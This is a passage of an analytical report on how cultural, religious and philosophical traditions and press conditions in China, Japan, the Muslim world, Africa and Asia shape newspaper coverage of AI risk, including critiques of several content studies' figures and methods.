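Ding, in *The Bostrom of China?*, compares the Chinese philosopher Zhao Tingyang to Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* made the extinction argument famous. Zhou, reviewing Zhao's 2022 book in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, writes that Zhao thinks the danger would come from a self-aware AI that could rewrite its own programs. Zhao wants any such system to have a self-destruct mechanism, and says that only a system based on the traditional idea of *tianxia* ("all under heaven") can manage the world's technological risks.

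Zhao explained this system to the sociologist Sari Hanafi in an interview, *Tianxia System and Smart Democracy* (Hanafi, 2024). It has three principles:

- **Internalisation.** The whole world belongs to one shared system, so no country can push costs onto outsiders.
- **Relational rationality.** Reducing hostility between countries comes before maximising any country's own interest.
- **Confucian improvement.** One party's position improves if and only if everyone else's does too.

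The third principle is very demanding, and stricter than the usual economic standard. Suppose a new model would make the United States and China each $100 billion richer and leave Kenya as it was. Economists would call this a Pareto improvement, because somebody gains and nobody loses, but it is not a Confucian improvement, because Kenya gains nothing. Extinction would fail both standards, so the Confucian one adds nothing to the case for preventing it. It does add a reason to hold back a safe and useful model until everyone shares in the benefits.

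The argument for a world authority doesn't depend on *tianxia*. If countries race because each fears the others, only something above them may be able to stop the race, and Bostrom has argued that dangerous technologies may require much stronger global governance. But *tianxia* affects the kind of agreement Zhao could accept. A system with "no outside" could hardly begin by shutting out one of the two leading countries, as Amodei's plan does. Global Times also opposes Amodei's plan, but a Chinese newspaper has an obvious national reason to do so. Zhao's principle would equally rule out a Chinese agreement that excluded Americans.

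Writers who draw on Chinese traditions disagree about what a good superintelligence would be like. Zeng Yi hopes it would develop its own morality, but Zhao would prefer it to have no values or emotions, because people use theirs to justify making enemies.

Bing Song directs the China centre of the Berggruen Institute, an American think tank. In *Applying Ancient Chinese Philosophy To Artificial Intelligence*, Song argues that existential risk has caused less panic in China than in the West because Confucianism, Daoism and Buddhism do not put people above the rest of nature, so a more capable being is less of a shock. Daoist stories are already full of immortals, and the *I Ching*, or *Book of Changes*, teaches that change is normal.

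Song's own essay contains the best objections. Song writes that a human-centred outlook is still prevalent in rapidly industrialising China, which makes it hard to attribute present Chinese attitudes to its absence. Song adds that respect for nature could be a reason to suppress AI, since AI is not natural, and that Confucian scholars seem the most alarmed, because robots that care for the elderly threaten family duties. Zhao hesitates to call China a Confucian society today.

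The evidence that Chinese people are calm about AI is often about something else. In *Uncanny Valets*, Rees cites a 2018 survey in which 65% of Chinese people expected robots and AI to improve job opportunities. That is a view about employment, which people can hold without being influenced by Daoism.

Chinese writers also draw freely on Western ideas. In *AI时代的数智治理* ("Digital governance in the age of AI"), the Fudan University professor Chen Yun quotes the eleventh-century Confucian Zhang Zai, but only to illustrate the German sociologist Max Weber's distinction between whether a goal is worth pursuing and how to reach it efficiently. In *人類能逃離存在危機嗎？* ("Can humanity escape an existential crisis?"), a Hong Kong Economic Journal column on superintelligence, the bioethicist 劉善雅 (2025) appeals to "contributive justice", the idea that everyone has a right and a duty to take part in society. 劉善雅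 worries that total dependence on AI would undermine that participation, and doesn't mention Confucius.

### God's deputies

Muslim writers often start from the Quran's description of the human being as *khalifa*, God's deputy on earth. Bayraklılar applied this idea to AI in *Remaining human in the age of artificial intelligence (2)*, published in August 2026 in Yeni Asya, a Turkish daily with ties to followers of the theologian Said Nursi. In the Quran, God orders the angels to bow to Adam, and Iblis, the devil, refuses because he was made from fire and Adam only from clay. Bayraklılar says that Iblis saw the material but missed the meaning God had entrusted to it, and that people repeat his mistake when they measure human worth by speed, knowledge or efficiency and conclude that a faster machine is worth more. Bayraklılar adds that AI is not Iblis, since it has no consciousness and cannot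 rebel.

Bayraklılar's religious argument is less vulnerable to progress in AI than one that bases human worth on reasoning or creativity, because it does not require people to be better than machines at anything. The column weakens this advantage by also saying that AI cannot feel shame or be shaken by death, which a future machine might prove wrong. A secular writer could also agree that human worth does not depend on performance.

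A Christian could argue the same way from the belief that God created people in his own image. *When Machines Learn, Must Wisdom Lead?*, a February 2026 column in India's Deccan Herald, puts that belief alongside passages from the Bhagavad Gita and the Quran and concludes from all three that AI should serve people and must not replace their judgement. At least in these columns, religious and secular writers differ more than Eastern and Western writers do.

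The idea of vicegerency doesn't lead to a single attitude towards AI either. The Arabic blog post *الذكاء الاصطناعي ضمن بوصلة القرآن* (Al Jazeera, 2025) ("AI within the compass of the Quran") uses it to argue that people hold the earth in trust, so they may use AI to relieve suffering but not to violate human dignity or abolish the human role. It treats talk of a technological "singularity" that frees people from death as arrogance. *ഭാവി യന്ത്രങ്ങളുടേതല്ല, മനുഷ്യരുടേതാണ്* (Siraj, 2026) ("The future belongs to people, not machines"), from a Malayalam-language daily in the Indian state of Kerala, draws on the same idea but is hopeful. It says that when a machine does the work of ten people, this means first of all that their labour has become lighter, though society must protect those who lose their jobs.

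Vicegerency, the idea that God entrusted people with the earth, matters most to the question of whether people may delegate its government to machines. On this view they may not, even if a machine would govern better. A secular writer who cares only about results would find that position much harder to defend.

Other religious references only introduce the subject. In Arab News' *Democracy is in retreat and its adversaries on the rise*, from September 2026, Eyad Abu Shakra opens with a saying of the caliph Ali about death advancing on someone in retreat. His argument does not depend on the saying and relies instead on Coxon, Hinton and Bernie Sanders' quarrel with Musk.

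### Whether Japan is unafraid

The best-known cultural explanation concerns Japan. *Why Westerners Fear Robots and the Japanese Do Not*, an essay by former MIT Media Lab director Joi Ito, presents the popular version. Ito argues that Japanese people can accept a robot as another being with a spirit because Shinto finds spirits in natural things and in objects. He adds that they grew up with friendly fictional robots such as Astro Boy. Westerners, he argues, draw a sharper line between people and things, and their history of industrial-scale slavery makes them afraid that their machines will revolt.

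The essay wrongly calls Shinto Japan's official religion, a status it lost in 1945 when the Allied occupation ended state support for it. The reasoning also has gaps. A spirit in an object need not be friendly, and Japanese folklore includes *tsukumogami*, old tools that come to life and sometimes take revenge on the owners who threw them away. Ito acknowledges that the West also has friendly robots, such as R2-D2 from *Star Wars*. In the Astro Boy stories, the robot's creator rejects him and sells him to a circus.

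*Does Japan really have robot mania?* (MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho, 2008) tested the idea by comparing staff at an American and a Japanese university. The staff answered ordinary questions and completed implicit measures, which infer people's associations indirectly, typically from how quickly they sort words and pictures. The Japanese staff reported far more experience with robots, but both groups associated pleasant things more with people than with robots. University staff are not typical of either country, and the study is too old to describe Japan today. But it shows that a country can use many robots without its people feeling especially warm towards them.

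Some surveys find more moral concern for robots in Japan than in the United States, which supports part of Ito's account. But even if Shinto made people fond of robots, they could still fear AI. A person can think it wrong to kick a robot dog and still fear an AI that breaks into banks. 親松, the TV Asahi bureau chief, accepts the loss-of-control argument and wants developers to slow down.

The popular account also has a political history. Ito heard it from a Japanese professor at a Honda Foundation meeting in the late 1980s. The conference paper *Agency, Politics, and Ideology in the Histories of Japanese Robotics* (July 2026) traces the rhetoric to nationalist writing earlier that decade, and says that policymakers repeatedly used it to promote conservative policies and avoid social reform. The paper attributes the development of robots with apparent empathy to labour shortages, a slowing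 economy and companies that saw lonely people as a market.

Foreign scholars have helped to spread the idea that animism explains Japanese acceptance of robots. Gygi, in *Robot Companions*, describes anthropologists who attribute this acceptance to an "animist unconscious". The philosopher Makoto Kureha (呉羽) criticises such "techno-animism" theories, which some people use to argue that Japan has an advantage in building a society where people and machines live together. Asia Times makes much the same claim about China.

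In *Imagining AI*, a collection of essays from many countries, the editors Cave and Dihal (2023) say that visions of intelligent machines vary greatly across religious, philosophical, literary and cinematic traditions, although Hollywood's dominate in the English-speaking West and beyond. Stories are weak evidence of what a population fears, however, and the book's own chapter on Japan, by Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White, examines "the politics of cultural difference". In *Artificial emotional intelligence beyond East and West*, White and Katsuno compare American and European work on machines that recognise emotion with *kansei* engineering, a Japanese field that began a decade earlier. They find that engineers build cultural assumptions about emotion into their systems, so culture matters here through the choices of particular designers, which researchers can examine, rather than through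 a national character.

### Nations with one mind

Critics object that cultural explanations assume everyone in a nation thinks alike. *AI Imaginaries in Asia* (Schneider and Yu, 2025) illustrates this assumption with the Hollywood film *The Creator*, in which a technophobic West makes war on an AI-friendly Asia. The paper connects the film to techno-Orientalism, the Western tradition of imagining Asia as exotic and futuristic. Asian writers can use the same stereotype to flatter their own countries, as Asia Times does.

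The stereotype also hides disagreement. Song and Zhao work from the same classics, but Song uses them to explain calm, while Zhao uses them to propose a world authority that could restrain dangerous technology. A tradition that can support both alarm and calm cannot by itself explain why a country feels either. Such explanations are also too easy to invent afterwards. A columnist could attribute Indians' relative lack of worry about AI to Hindu ideas about cycles of destruction and renewal, but could have cited ahimsa if polls had found them especially afraid.

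Defenders can drop the claim about national minds and still argue that a shared moral language affects which remedies seem natural. Gray (2026) takes a similar view of Japan, where people who work with robots often mention Shinto and Buddhism. Gray treats these references as cultural vocabularies rather than signs of a single worldview. People with the same vocabulary can disagree, but they will probably find some proposals easier to explain than others. A Turkish minister who wants a human to approve every AI decision about prison sentences could tell religious voters that people must not hand over a trust from God. A minister in a more secular country would need another argument for the same rule.

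In *The AI Wisdom Gap*, which the Indian newspaper OrissaPost carried in May 2026, Al Marzouqi and Shields argue that faith traditions preserve centuries of moral reasoning and that religious leaders remain among the most trusted figures. They conclude that the important question is whose moral traditions AI systems reflect. They work with an interfaith organisation, so they have an interest in that conclusion. But their point about trust matters in practice, because a safety rule that people consider foreign may be harder to pass and enforce.

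None of these works shows how large the effect is. A survey experiment could measure it by showing South Africans the same proposal for collective control of data, justified to half of them by ubuntu and to the other half by privacy rights. If support were equal, the shared language would matter less than its defenders think. If the appeal to ubuntu raised support, governments could use it to pass a good rule or to make a bad one sound familiar, as Japanese policymakers did when they talked about the nation's love of robots and put off reform.

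## Imported copy, press control and national interest as explanations

Religious and philosophical traditions may affect which remedies are easy to defend, but they don't explain why Indian newspapers report harm from AI so much less often than American or South African ones. Three more ordinary explanations might, and each makes predictions that evidence can contradict:

- **Imported copy.** Newspapers that cannot afford technology reporters print what foreign agencies send them. Their coverage should resemble that of their suppliers, and should differ mainly in the articles their own staff write.
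- **Press control.** Editors print what the government wants or tolerates. Among countries of similar wealth, the less free presses should stay closer to official policy on AI and show less disagreement.
- **National interest.** Writers frame AI in ways that suit their country. Countries that build frontier models should frame risk differently from those that buy them, and China's partners should write more kindly about Chinese AI.

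### Who writes African coverage

The most detailed evidence on imported copy comes from Africa. In *AI hype through an African lens*, Nkoala, Matsilele, Ndlovu and Bosch (2025) examined 724 articles published between June 2022 and December 2023 by online outlets in 26 African countries. They call the countries Anglophone, although Mali, Chad and Morocco are among them.

The researchers began with 44,572 links from the media archive of Code for Africa, a civic-technology network, and kept the 7,699 articles with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the headline. South Africa and Nigeria supplied 73% of these, so they drew random samples from the countries with the most articles and kept every article from the rest. Of the resulting 948 articles, 224 had dead links or text the researchers could not open.

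Technology sections carried 36% of the articles, general news 24%, business 19% and opinion 6%. The paper assigns 21% to "other" sections such as lifestyle and sport, but the named sections add up to 98%, so the true figure is probably about 2%.

Nkoala and colleagues argue that this placement presents AI as a tool and a business opportunity, and makes its social effects less prominent. "Google", "Microsoft" and "ChatGPT" were among the most frequent words, while "Africa" and "African" were scarce. The researchers found warnings, including a predicted "bloodbath" in employment and reports of sextortion, but judged that optimism outweighed them, though they give no percentages for tone. Only 6% of the 724 items were opinion pieces, or about 43 from 26 countries, so the study is much better evidence about African news than about African commentary.

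### What the 21% counts

A different 21%, the share that comes from "Western-based news entities", has attracted more attention. The researchers repeat it in their summary for general readers, *Hype and Western values are shaping AI reporting in Africa*, which Daily Maverick reprinted from The Conversation, a website for articles by academics.

African outlets published all 724 articles, but about 150 of them (21%) credited a Western news organisation as the author. Another 5% carried the names of Western journalists. The 21% counts authorship, not how many outlets are Western, how much Western copy Africans read, or whether an article takes a Western view.

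The Western material is mostly agency copy. The French agency AFP wrote 15% of all the articles and Reuters wrote 6%. The BBC (2%) and CNN (1%) bring the sum to 24%, so the paper's total for Western sources doesn't quite match its figures for individual outlets. Research Snipers, a website about gadgets and technology companies, wrote another 13%, which is too much to be included in the Western total. Press releases made up 9%.

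African journalists, news organisations and content creators wrote 29% of the articles, compared with 26% for Western organisations and journalists together. The paper also lists a separate 4% for "African-based news entities", which would bring the African total to 33%. These figures contradict the paper's claims that Western authors "dominate coverage" (abstract) and outnumber African ones (discussion). Identifiable foreign authors as a whole did write more than African ones, with 38% of the articles once the 12% from Asian news organisations is included.

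The sampling also affects these percentages. South Africa and Nigeria accounted for nearly three quarters of the 7,699 articles but only 21% of the 948 that the researchers selected, while Libya's share rose from 1.5% to 9%. The paper's example of a Research Snipers article ran in Libya's Tripoli Post, so one outlet that relies heavily on one supplier could have raised that supplier's share substantially. A typical reader in Lagos may see much more or much less foreign copy than the study suggests.

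A proper test of the explanation would compare the frames in agency articles with those in articles by Africans. Nkoala and colleagues leave that comparison for future research. Their examples suggest that agency copy isn't uniformly enthusiastic. One AFP story on the Ghanaian site Yen reported critics calling Elon Musk's 2023 letter about AI a "hot mess" of hype.

The 27-country study of harms offers an indirect test of the imported-copy explanation. If African newspapers mostly repeated Western agency copy, they should report much the same harms as the Western press, but they gave more attention to societal risks and less to existential ones. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because more than half of the small African sample was Nigerian, and large Nigerian newspapers can afford more of their own reporting than a website in South Sudan can.

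### Copy that moves between Asian newspapers

Asian newspapers also import copy from each other. On 18 September 2025, the Philippine Daily Inquirer printed *AI's greatest risk* (2025), Dong Ting's China Daily column on how states define AI risk. The credit at the end reads "China Daily/Asia News Network".

Asia News Network is an alliance of about 20 newspapers that share articles, including Pakistan's Dawn, The Jakarta Post, The Korea Herald and The Straits Times. Editors founded it in 1999 so that Asian journalists could cover Asia for Asian readers. They also wanted to save money on international wire subscriptions, which had become more expensive after the 1997 financial crisis, according to the Inquirer's *Asia News Network to begin new chapter as legal entity in Singapore* (2020). The network therefore began partly as a substitute for Western copy. China Daily joined in 2000, and its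 publisher sits on the board.

The network's members may share more opinion pieces in future. At a network meeting in Beijing, Dawn's editor, Zaffar Abbas, suggested that members share a broader range of opinions and editorials, China Daily reported.

The version of Dong's column that Filipino readers saw in the Inquirer leaves out the remarks about Anthropic's "constitutional AI" and about professions that benefit from particular stories of risk. The remaining text is mostly about governments, so it reads more like a comment on diplomacy than the original does.

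On 12 February 2026, China Daily published English excerpts from Zeng Yi's interview with People's Daily. The Macau Post Daily ran them twelve days later with the line "Courtesy of China Daily". The Macau paper is not a member of the network, so it must have had some other arrangement. The credit implies permission but does not state the terms. Because Macau is part of China, this is a weak example of an argument crossing a national border.

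China Daily has formal agreements with other outlets. The China-Global South Project reports a content-sharing deal with Kenya's Capital FM. Lingua Sinica, the China Media Project's database, lists a 2016 arrangement for a regular "China Watch" insert in The Jakarta Post. EBA (2026), a Swedish committee that evaluates foreign aid, used the same database to count at least 133 Chinese media summits, forums, official tours and cooperation agreements in the 22 months to October 2025, about six a month.

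Western outlets have signed such agreements too. France's Le Figaro has published a "China Watch" supplement, and in 2016 Britain's MailOnline agreed to exchange about 40 articles a week with People's Daily, according to Lingua Sinica. The German news agency dpa offers its customers up to 50 articles a day from Asia News Network's members.

Researchers can easily exclude a labelled insert from a content study, but a network reprint is harder to exclude because it appears on the opinion page among local columns. Software that analyses only the text would record Dong's view as Filipino. The reprint is still evidence about the Inquirer's editors, who chose it from a whole region's columns.

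Imported copy explains why national presses resemble each other. It can explain their differences only if newspapers have different suppliers or choose different articles from the same supplier, and then the editors' choices still need to be explained.

### Similar incomes, different press freedom

Press control is hard to separate from poverty, since a newspaper may avoid criticism because it has no money for reporters. Comparing countries of similar income reduces this problem. Reporters Without Borders ranks 180 countries and territories by press freedom each year. The 2026 ranks below come from Seasia's *This Country Leads Press Freedom in Southeast Asia* (2026), Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan ranked 28th globally in 2026 Press Freedom Index, down four places* (2026) and, for China, the organisation's statement on ReliefWeb.

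| Income level | Freer press | Less free press |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-middle | Philippines, 114th | Vietnam, 174th |
| Upper-middle | Malaysia, 95th | China, 178th |
| High (Singapore is richer) | Taiwan, 28th | Singapore, 123rd |

The large content studies did not match countries in this way, so each pair has more evidence for one country than for the other. Filipinos disagree openly about whether AI will wipe out call centres, but this report has no comparable evidence for Vietnam. A Straits Times columnist suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing, but this is weak evidence of press independence in Singapore, because accusing a Californian company carries no risk at home for a Singaporean writer. A column attacking the Singapore government's own AI policy would be a better test.

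Even the least free press can publish varied views. In China Daily's *Openness and cooperation key for AI development* (2025), the computer scientist Qi Guojun was more sceptical than Zeng and pointed to a lack of evidence and scientific consensus. Edesess denied the risk of losing control in January 2026, and Zeng called for a slowdown in February. In March, China Daily published *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), an interview about AI agents with Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. Wu describes large models as statistical systems that lack genuine perception.

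Press control doesn't force every Chinese writer to agree on superintelligence. It may have more effect on whom they can blame. In an interview, Zeng calls for the most restraint but names no Chinese company and praises Beijing's governance initiatives. By contrast, South African columnists attacked their own government over the invented sources in its AI policy.

The evidence from India is mixed on whether press control explains hopeful coverage of AI. Indian and Chinese newspapers are both more hopeful about AI than British and American ones, and India ranks 157th in the index, only 21 places above China, according to WBOC, an American broadcaster. But Indian writers criticise their government's handling of deepfakes and disagree in print about how to regulate AI. The index also covers journalists' safety, the law and media finances, so a low rank does not show that officials dictate what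 columnists write about AI.

A government that controls the press can order alarming articles if it wants its citizens to be afraid, and Chen Yixin's list of AI's threats to the state was alarming. If press control explains the coverage, its tone should match what the government wants, whether that is hope or fear. Testing this explanation therefore requires measuring what the government wants as well as the tone of the coverage.

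### What silence can show

The absence of an opinion from a country's newspapers is useful evidence about whether people hold it only if the newspapers would probably have printed it. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that some commentators in a country want its AI laboratories to pause, and then finds no column that says so. If a free press would have had a 90% chance of printing such a column, its absence lowers the researcher's estimate to about 9%. If a controlled press would have had only a 10% chance of printing it, the estimate falls only to about 47%.

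The same silence can still show something about the limits on the press when it is compared with other coverage. If newspapers cover accidents at foreign laboratories in detail but never mention similar accidents at home that other sources have confirmed, editors are probably avoiding the subject. When a topic disappears from many outlets at once, that is stronger evidence of an official instruction, whereas a topic that has never appeared may simply not interest anyone.

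CNTI, a research centre that studies news and technology, reviewed government AI policies from seven regions and found no mention of "freedom of speech" in those from the Middle East and North Africa. It notes that this fits the region's low press freedom rankings. The absence is suggestive, but it could easily be chance, because only 19 documents across all seven regions addressed freedom of speech and expression, an average of fewer than three per region.

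### Foreign coverage of Chinese AI

The national-interest explanation has had one fairly direct test, an undergraduate thesis by Asya Vaisberg of Pomona College in California. Feng Xiao, also of Pomona, was its reader. George Washington University's *The 38th North American Conference on Chinese Linguistics (NACCL-38) Program* (2026) lists the study as a poster by both of them, though the university only hosted the conference.

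Vaisberg (2026), in *News Media Sentiment Toward Chinese AI*, asked whether news coverage of Chinese AI is more favourable in countries with closer ties to China. Vaisberg measured those ties by public opinion of China and by membership of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of infrastructure lending and investment abroad. The thesis covers news from May 2023 to May 2024 in 12 countries: Italy, Greece, Portugal, Romania, Brazil, Peru, Pakistan, the Philippines, Egypt, Russia, Australia and the United States.

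For each country, Vaisberg collected one set of articles about AI and another about AI and China, then used Microsoft's software to classify each article as positive, neutral or negative. The set about AI alone served as a control, because newspapers that are negative about all technology would otherwise look hostile to China.

Between 60% and 75% of the AI articles were negative, and adding China barely changed the balance. Neither Belt and Road membership nor public opinion of China was significantly related to their tone. Vaisberg concludes that these results contradict commercial liberalism, the theory that economic ties make countries friendlier, and show the limits of China's soft power.

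The result is evidence against a strong link but cannot rule out a moderate one, because with only 12 countries a correlation has to exceed about 0.58 to be statistically significant. Membership is also a crude measure, since Italy announced in December 2023, midway through the period, that it was leaving the initiative.

Some of the reported correlations mean less than they seem to. The correlation between negative and neutral scores for coverage of Chinese AI is −0.912, but the software's three scores for each article add up to 1, so when one rises, the total of the other two has to fall. The correlation between neutral scores in the two sets of articles is reported as −0.647 in one place and 0.971 in another.

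An article can also have a negative tone without being critical of Chinese AI. An Egyptian article that condemns American chip controls as unfair to China would contain many hostile words and might well score as negative. Carma classed 57% of AI coverage in 2025 as positive, according to Middle East AI News, almost the reverse of Vaisberg's result. The years and countries differ, but so large a gap probably also reflects different definitions of "positive".

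News coverage of the Belt and Road itself does differ between countries. *Global trends in countries' perceptions of the Belt and Road Initiative*, published by the Brussels think tank Bruegel, also measured the tone of news reports. The initiative's image deteriorated in many places between 2017 and 2022 but stayed positive in sub-Saharan Africa. A railway or a loan affects the country that receives it, so newspapers there have a national interest to write about. Few countries had a comparable stake in Chinese AI in 2023, before cheap Chinese models became common abroad. A repeat of Vaisberg's study with articles from 2026 might find a stronger relationship.

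National interest does not easily explain one example from the Philippines. The country has a bitter dispute with China over the South China Sea, yet one of its leading newspapers printed a Chinese academic's column that criticised the American definition of AI risk and treated China's gently. The newspaper's membership of a network that supplies such columns explains this better than anything the Philippines stood to gain.

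### Builders and buyers

In the four-country comparison of newspapers, building frontier AI did not determine how a country's press framed risk. The United States and China both build it, but their newspapers fell on opposite sides. The hopeful Chinese papers had more in common with those in India, which buys most of its advanced AI from abroad.

The share of articles that report a harm doesn't follow the division between countries with and without frontier laboratories either. It was about the same in the United States as in South Africa, which has none. In the six-country study by Allaham and colleagues, American outlets had a high share for AI system safety, which would fit the idea that countries building AI write more about technical failures. But Israeli outlets had a higher share, and Israel has no company to match OpenAI or Anthropic.

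The comparison of The New York Times, De Volkskrant and Folha de S.Paulo covers one country that builds AI, the United States, and two that buy it, the Netherlands and Brazil. The University of Manchester describes the coverage as more nuanced and critical than earlier research had assumed. The assumption that AI is inevitable appeared in all three newspapers. Buying AI rather than building it does not seem to make a country's journalists less critical of it, at least at large national dailies.

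Whether a country builds AI matters more for the remedies its writers propose, because no South African law can stop a training run in California. Chinese writers object to chip controls that an American might regard as a safety measure. National interest explains these differences over remedies well, but it explains little about how frightening the technology seems.

The national interest explanation is also too flexible if any position can count as serving the nation. Mint found reasons for India both to fear a slowdown and to welcome one, so we can't predict an Indian columnist's view from India's interest.

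### Disagreement within India

None of the three explanations easily accounts for the disagreements in the Indian press. The Indian Express published both a column in which Sridharan rejects estimates of extinction and an editorial that treats the danger as real. Gopal wants certification before release, Kumar wants thresholds based on what a model can do, and the government's guidelines put innovation ahead of restraint. Yet these writers can read the same agency reports and work under the same press laws, and India's place in the AI market is the same for all of them.

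Imported copy, press control and national interest are all characteristics of a country, so they can at most explain its average coverage. They may help to explain why Indian outlets report harm in a quarter of their AI articles instead of two fifths, though the Indian average comes from only four websites.

Differences between writers in the same country need to be explained by something that varies within it, such as politics or profession. Kumar, a former defence secretary, proposes a regulator with standing authority to act quickly, while Sridharan, who advises companies, offers questions much like an auditor's. Their careers may explain these proposals better than their nationality does, though two columnists are far too few to show it.
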